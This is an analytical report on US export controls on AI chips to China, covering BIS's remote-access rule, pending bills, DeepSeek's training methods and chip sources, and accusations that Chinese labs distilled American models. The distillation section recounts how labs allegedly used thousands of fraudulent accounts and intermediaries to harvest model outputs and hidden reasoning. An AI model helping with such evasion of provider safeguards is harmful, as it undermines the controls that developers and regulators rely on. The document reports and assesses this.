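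### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had advised that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship goods, software or technology to the customer. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate such rentals but has not become law. According to Fedasiuk, the Commerce Department's lawyers had considered the question as early as the mid-2000s and concluded that the department lacked this authority.

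The rule's origin is also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

BIS has a reasonable argument for restricting new shipments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict exports of controlled goods to particular end uses, and serving a large Chinese customer can be such a use. Its position is weaker for chips already abroad, because it has to treat a change of customer as a "transfer" when no chip has moved. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

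Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now also says that this requirement already covered chips if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing power. It wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable, though BIS's earlier advice seems to justify stronger criticism. In early December the interim final rule was still in force, and BIS was taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

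### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that it should be allowed to sell chips to China because tight controls push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, whose products improve as more people use them. Selling them American chips would slow this down and give Washington something to withhold later. Opponents reply that China will invest in its own chips anyway, so each sale only adds to its compute.

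A former congressman defends a version of Nvidia's case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to regulate commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers then built supply chains without American parts and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, named after the American arms regulations they avoided. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, and cites Huawei's shipments in China, which rose from just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

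The satellite case is a good warning about customers in third countries, who could buy from someone else. It is less useful for predicting China's own progress. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking tools from a supplier outside American influence, because the leading makers are in the United States and allied countries.

Huawei's sales growth is also inconclusive. Because HBM was scarce and Huawei already couldn't meet demand, another Chinese customer switching from Nvidia would have waited for chips, adding little to Huawei's output in 2026. Over a longer period, the extra demand could help Huawei more by financing new factories and giving developers a reason to fix its software.

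Chinese purchasing decisions support part of each argument. Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, almost as much compute as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

The Chinese government has limited imports of both the H20 and the H200. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this as giving up American chips in order to drive self-reliance. Chinese developers want the compute now, but their government wants them to buy from Chinese factories, a disagreement much like the one over the H200 in Washington.

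Beijing evidently agrees with Nvidia that relying on foreign chips could hold back Chinese chipmakers, or it would have had little reason to restrict imports. But this weakens Nvidia's conclusion, because a government that regards dependence as a danger can limit it by letting in only as many foreign chips as it needs while its own factories grow. Beijing also knows that Washington banned the H20 and lifted the ban within four months, so it would be unwise to rely on American supplies even if it wanted to.

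Earlier chip sales to China also did not stop it from investing in its own chip industry. The memory maker CXMT started six years before the first of these controls, and SMIC was expanding its 7-nanometre production while Chinese firms were buying H20s. China might have invested less if it had never lost access to the best chips, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Rhodium's scenarios help show how much depends on the answer. It estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms, counting what those firms rent:

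| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: strong enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Nvidia is completely right, loose controls keep Chinese production weak and strict controls make it strong. In that case, the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls give it a much larger lead in 2027 than loose ones. If Nvidia is wrong and Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy, strict controls give the United States a larger lead in both years.

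On these figures, strict controls do at least as well as selling chips up to 2030, even if they greatly speed up Chinese chipmaking. The case for selling has to rest on the years after 2030, when China would be better placed with strong factories than with weak ones, on the value of a threat to cut off supplies, or on doubt about whether Washington can enforce strict controls at all. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.

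### What denial can achieve

The same control can delay one rival by years and another by months, as three made-up cases show. Without controls, each rival would acquire 500,000 H100e a year and reach its target of 1 million in two years.

| Yearly supply, in H100e | Time needed if legal sales stop |
|---|---|
| 100,000 made at home, 400,000 bought legally | 10 years |
| 400,000 made at home, 100,000 bought legally | 2.5 years |
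| 100,000 made at home, 100,000 bought legally, 300,000 smuggled | 2.5 years, or 4 if officials also halve the smuggling |

Denying foreign chips delays the first rival by eight years because it depends on them, but delays the second by only six months because it can mostly build on its own. A government might still want those six months, but it should not expect the second rival to give up.

For the third rival, a stricter legal threshold achieves little because most of its chips are smuggled. Halving the smuggling adds 18 months, while ending legal sales adds six. Inspectors and customs records therefore matter more for this rival than the exact performance at which a chip needs a licence.

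China currently resembles the first and third rivals if the target is today's frontier, because its own factories supply a minority of its compute and still use foreign parts. It resembles the second more closely as the forecast gets longer. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the growth of Chinese chipmaking becomes the main influence on the gap towards 2030. Chip controls imposed now therefore have the most effect in the next few years, and controls on tools and memory determine how quickly that effect declines.

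Recent enforcement has been uneven. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. A separate rule would extend restrictions to affiliates of firms on the Entity List, making it harder for a listed firm to continue under another name. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.

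### Location checks and the bills in Congress

A chip that reports its location would make diversion much easier to detect. One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away the chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply that no other chip could produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the message left must come from within about 500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, which is some 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because a busy network could also cause the delay.

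Such a check could have helped find Megaspeed's missing processors. It wouldn't show who was using a chip over a network, so it can't replace checks on customers. A chip that stops replying might be broken, switched off or in China, but if several thousand chips from one buyer stopped replying at the same time, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

The chip industry has called compulsory tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia will now require smaller AI cloud firms outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although software that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

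Congress is considering a legal requirement, along with three other bills. Their status on 4 December 2026 was:

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access | As above |
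| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools for China, then apply American controls to their companies | As above |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority to license remote access | Not law |

The first three are close to passing. Eastland reports that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure that would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. This time, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, though by mid-November it had not endorsed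 the bills.

An earlier version of that act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences before BIS issued them, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2.

The MATCH Act would do the most to limit what China can build at home. Its sponsors originally wanted to stop companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, which could have reduced existing production as well as future growth. They have since softened the bill to allow this work with American permission. The effect on Chinese factories would depend on how often officials grant permission and how much of the maintenance Chinese engineers can already do themselves.

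The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not, and the bill expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If the remote-access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act become law first, they may give BIS much of the authority that critics say its November rule lacks.

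## DeepSeek: what one laboratory built and what it obtained

DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, founded in 2023 and financed by a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024, and a month later R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek trained both models on Nvidia's chips. Even so, when R1 came close to the best American models in mathematics and coding, many people concluded that China could manage without foreign chips. The question has come up again with the V4 models of April 2026, because Huawei says DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training.

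Outsiders can see much of what DeepSeek built because it publishes its weights and describes its methods in detail, but it is harder for them to establish what it obtained from others.

### The methods

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, every token passes through the whole network. V3 instead uses a *mixture of experts*. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token.

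A router may keep picking the same experts, so that the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a training penalty that makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead raises the router's scores for underused experts and lowers them for overused ones. The larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion, or about 3%, for each token.

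The second method saves memory. To generate each token, a model uses stored data about all the earlier ones, called the *attention cache*. With V3's dimensions, a standard cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses these to 576, about a 57th as many, and reconstructs what it needs. The saving over DeepSeek's rivals is smaller, because many of them shrink the cache in other ways. V4 also merges the data for neighbouring tokens. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when V4-Pro handles a million tokens, its cache is 10% the size of its predecessor's and each new token takes 27% as much arithmetic.

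DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An Nvidia H800 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but the larger rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek therefore split the numbers into small blocks, gave each block its own scale so that one large value couldn't reduce precision outside its block, and added up the results at higher precision.

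R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass a test. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and software marks them right or wrong. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely:

**advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores**

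If 4 out of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. DeepSeek first tried this method on V3 without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on an American mathematics competition.

DeepSeek used some techniques that others had developed. Google researchers had published mixture-of-experts language models years earlier. V4 uses Muon, a training algorithm that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, and its connections between layers build on work from ByteDance. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek extensive help in getting more performance out of its H800s.

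### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.664 million H800 hours for the main training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for the final tuning. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the cost is:

**2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million**

The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are believable. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so V3's 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would therefore have averaged 343 trillion operations a second, or 17% of an H800's 8-bit peak, which is well within what a competent team can achieve.

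However, the figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and data, and it counts chips only through the $2 rent, though DeepSeek had to have them before it could start. At the average Hopper price of $25,000, the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used would have cost about $51 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000, again counting only chip time.

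Newspapers compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which made DeepSeek look far cheaper than it was. The figure is the cost of the computing a laboratory needs to train such a model once it knows exactly how, and a rival that has to find the method for itself needs much more computing.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

The evidence for lawful purchases is strong. High-Flyer built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022, and its engineers later described the cluster in a paper. The H800s used for V3 were legal to buy until October 2023.

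The House Select Committee claimed in April 2025 that DeepSeek relied on tens of thousands of chips that were restricted at that time. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the chips restricted by then included H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally. SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H100s. The H100s would be the suspicious ones, because Nvidia could never legally sell them to China, but SemiAnalysis didn't publish evidence that would let an outsider check the number.

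In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. As PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) retells it, buyers ordered 2,000 to 2,300 of the chips for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China labelled as something else. Nvidia called this far-fetched and said it had seen no substantiation. According to PhoneArena, DeepSeek also denied it, supposedly saying it was using H800s and Huawei's 910C. The Supermicro indictment three months later made such elaborate smuggling easier to believe, but it didn't name DeepSeek as a customer.

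A senior Trump administration official went further in February 2026, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond.

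Better evidence came from the models themselves. In November 2026 the researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which looks for traces of the random numbers that filled each model's weights before training. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains how those numbers can identify a chip. The software that fills the weights divides the job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97; with 40, it fills 1, 41 and 81. Training overwrites most of this pattern, but a few weights, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training text, keep their original values.

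DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and chip layout, then tested the best matches on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, bit for bit. An H100 reproduced V3's rows but none of V4-Flash's. DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

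This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek did the whole training run on them, because a developer can set a model's initial weights on one machine and train it on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which was mostly legal at the time. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the public code lacked the data for V4-Pro.

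V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which fits the chips in The Information's smuggling report, but V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which have a different number of processing units. If both readings are right, DeepSeek must have had another source of chips besides the 2,000 or so smuggled B200s.

| Claim | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,048 H800s | Strong. DeepSeek's own account agrees with the arithmetic, and the weights match Hopper chips, though they can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. |
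| It had tens of thousands of restricted chips | Moderate for the number, weak for any breach of the rules. |
| Smugglers dismantled servers and brought 2,000 or more Blackwells to it | Weak. Anonymous sources, and no public documents. |
| It trained V4 on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | Weak for the place, since only the unnamed official gives it. |
| It used Blackwells to create V4's starting weights | Strong for V4-Flash, moderate for V4-Pro until others can check the data. |
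| Huawei's chips did part of V4-Flash's training | Moderate. Huawei says so, but it is selling the chips. |

### Training on Chinese chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, apparently with official encouragement, and had run into unstable chips, slow connections between them and poor software. Huawei sent a team of engineers, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. The sources were anonymous, though their account fits the complaints of other Ascend users.

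In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company says it tested an important piece of software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The software lets a chip exchange data with other chips while it calculates, instead of stopping to wait. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, so a chip doing 1,000 trillion operations a second would need about 163 gigabytes a second. A faster connection than that brings little benefit, which is useful to a country whose imported chips had deliberately slowed links.

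But the speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times that DeepSeek reports for this software are for running models, so they aren't evidence that it trained V4 on Ascends. DeepSeek also checked its new software bit for bit against hand-written CUDA programs, so its engineers were evidently still using Nvidia's tools as their reference.

Huawei's claim concerns only V4-Flash. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said DeepSeek used its chips for part of that model's training, and DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia's. Quartz (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training ran on Huawei's chips. The part could have been small, because after the main training developers adjust a model with much less data, selected for the purpose, and this takes far fewer chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes such training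 for the V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips.

The most direct test of the indigenous assumption is LongCat-2.0, which the food delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) puts it at 1.6 trillion weights, the same size as V4-Pro. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens with over 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan didn't name the chipmaker, but *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) relays the company's description of how it handled faults in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips, so the chips were very probably Huawei's Ascends.

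Meituan's engineers had to deal with hardware failures, broken communication and numerical errors. They say they cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and eventually trained on over a trillion tokens a day. LongCat activates about 48 billion weights per token, so we can estimate how much each chip contributed:

**6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 67 trillion operations per second**

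Each of DeepSeek's H800s managed 343 trillion operations per second when training V3, about five times as many as each of Meituan's chips. Meituan's 50,000 chips therefore did the work of about 10,000 H800s. This comparison is rough because Meituan's figures are rounded and self-reported, and it may not have used every chip at once. Still, the gap is much larger than the one DeepSeek found when running models, where a 910C had about 60% of an H100's performance. Slow connections and immature software seem to reduce performance far more in training.

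When Meituan announced the model, nobody could download the weights to check the company's account. Unemployment Labs later examined the released weights and found no Nvidia fingerprint. This supports Meituan's account only weakly, because starting weights created on an ordinary processor would also lack that fingerprint. The details about faults are more persuasive, since they are the problems one would expect on Ascend chips.

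In an earlier case, Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend chips. They claimed results comparable to R1's. Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer does, so LongCat is stronger evidence that other Chinese laboratories can use them.

So far, few Chinese developers have chosen to do without Nvidia. Unemployment Labs found Blackwell patterns in recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, and Hopper patterns in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can do without Nvidia, but not necessarily without foreign components. If Meituan used 910Cs, many of them probably contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung.

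### How far behind V4 is

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months on standard reasoning tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). It was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

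The gap depends greatly on the test:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
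| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

V4-Pro does well on the public tests and much worse on the private ones. One explanation is that its training data included public questions or very similar ones. Another is that DeepSeek concentrated on the skills that well-known tests measure. In either case, the private results are a better guide to how the model will perform on unfamiliar work.

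To get a single figure for the lag, CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as examiners do to compare students who have sat different papers. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. Each extra 200 points of ability on CAISI's scale triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

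CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These steps guard against a bias towards finding a gap, which a sceptic might suspect because CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which enforces the chip controls. The more serious weakness is that the estimated lag depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and giving mathematics more weight would shorten the lag. The estimate also compares only released models, so it doesn't measure how far DeepSeek is behind American laboratories' unreleased ones.

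V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared them. This is an improvement, since CAISI's earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones.

### Taking away one component at a time

If DeepSeek had never obtained any Blackwells, its H800s would probably still have been enough for V4-Pro's final training run. The model's 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion training tokens imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, that would take 7.9 million H800 hours. Training would last about 160 days on the 2,048 chips it used for V3, or 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis thought it could use. DeepSeek would have lost time for experiments, and perhaps capacity to serve its users.

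In 2025, DeepSeek apparently couldn't have trained its next model without foreign-designed chips. By June 2026, only two months after V4 came out, Meituan had trained LongCat, a model of V4-Pro's size, without Nvidia chips, so an analyst who had assumed that a Chinese company needed them would have been wrong. But DeepSeek would have had to find tens of thousands of scarce Ascends and teach its engineers to use them, and it would have needed about five times as many chips for every experiment as well as for the final run. A delay of several months to a year seems plausible for a model of this size. LongCat is weak evidence about a model ten times larger, because a run at the same speed per chip would need half a million Ascends to finish in the same time.

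The evidence on foreign outputs is much thinner. The American official who described the Blackwells also said that DeepSeek had probably distilled American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same accusation. R1-Zero suggests that DeepSeek could teach a model to reason without copying another model's reasoning, as long as the answers could be checked. That would help less with writing or judgement, where software can't mark the answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes distillation at length, but from DeepSeek's own specialist models, which the laboratory trains separately in subjects such as mathematics and coding and then combines into one. Nobody has published a test of how much worse V4 would be without foreign outputs, so any estimate of their contribution in months would be a guess.

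The effects of DeepSeek's own methods are easier to measure. Without the changes since V3.2, each new token in a million-token text would take about 3.7 times as much arithmetic and ten times as much cache. The difference would be smaller for short texts. If V3 had used all 671 billion weights for every token, training would have taken 18 times as much computation. This figure exaggerates DeepSeek's contribution, since the basic idea of using only some of the weights for each token was public, and a good model that used all its weights could be much smaller.

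The gains from better chips and better methods multiply. If better methods make a chip three times as productive and an H800 does the work of five Ascends, a laboratory with both gets fifteen times as much from each chip as one with neither. That fifteenfold gain can't sensibly be divided into Chinese and foreign shares. Washington can try to deny Chinese laboratories the better chips, but DeepSeek has already published much of its methodology, and other Chinese laboratories can use it on whatever chips they have.

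## Copying closed models by distillation and theft

A rival can copy a closed model without permission by stealing its weights or by distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. Theft gives the rival an exact copy and requires only enough chips to run it, whereas distillation gives an approximation and requires a capable model to start from and the chips to train it further.

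### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. The News reports that OpenAI's main evidence was that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

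Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and doesn't sell them in China, published more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through data attached to their requests, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while MiniMax was still training the model concerned. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

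In September Anthropic returned to the subject in a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the seven laboratories it accused: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic's counts for five of them are:

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report |
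|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

The periods differ in length, so the table can't show how fast each campaign grew. In June, Anthropic had also told two senators that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). The 151 million figure covers most of that period, so adding the two would count many exchanges twice.

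The counts also overstate the training data. Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its own training systems, which is ordinary programming work. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes they kept Claude's answers for training. But a customer's request to tidy up an email is much less useful for training than a well-chosen mathematics problem.

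The White House made its own accusation on 23 April, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models through tens of thousands of accounts. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026) and conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times).

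In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said distillation was the core of the strategy of six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also says the Chinese government probably knows about the distillation.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek may have used these models for later versions of its own models. The list for Moonshot is also odd, because it includes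 gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its sister model Mythos, and Infobae reports that Zhipu abandoned an attempt to distill Fable. If that is the case Anthropic mentions, the agencies must have had evidence about Moonshot that Anthropic left out.

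Among the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately answer reporters' questions. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to hold back Chinese AI companies. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai treats the accusations as the start of another round of American technology controls.

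American companies also use distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on how much Chinese laboratories gained.

Outsiders can't check any of this because nobody has published the server logs or account records. Still, the evidence that people at these laboratories queried American models on a large scale is fairly strong. Competing American companies have reported it separately, and MiniMax's sudden change of target would be hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters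 to Chinese AI as a whole.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Early experiments with distillation were discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the new models' answers, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and improved very little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

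Distillation has worked much better since models began to write out their reasoning. The clearest comparison comes from DeepSeek's own paper on R1, published in January 2025. DeepSeek took an open model from Alibaba, Qwen with 32 billion weights, and improved it in two separate ways. One copy learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning. The other copy went through reinforcement learning on its own answers, much as R1 had. DeepSeek also taught a much smaller Qwen model from the same examples:

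| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 32B model came close to its teacher in mathematics and did far better than a copy trained without the teacher's examples. It was further behind the teacher in science, which requires factual knowledge as well as reasoning. The smallest model was trained on the same examples but gained much less from them.

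Distillation can work with very little data. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) trained a similar 32B Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and training on all 59,000 questions collected for the study raised it only to 53%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen had presumably learned the mathematics already, from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and learned from the examples how to use it.

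How well distillation works depends heavily on the student model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found that models with 3 billion weights or fewer often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from the long reasoning of a strong teacher model. A country with no good base model therefore gains little from training on a rival model's answers, while one with a model slightly behind the frontier may gain a lot.

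These experiments used school-style problems, mostly with one right answer, and a teacher model whose full reasoning the researchers could read. American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning, which is why the alleged campaigns tried so hard to extract it. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on whether distillation transfers the ability to do a week of programming work.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to extract capabilities at scale. The arithmetic supports only part of this. Suppose that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each and that all of them were useful. That is about 300 billion tokens. Training a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active weights on them would take:

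**6 × 49 billion × 300 billion ≈ 9 × 10²² operations**

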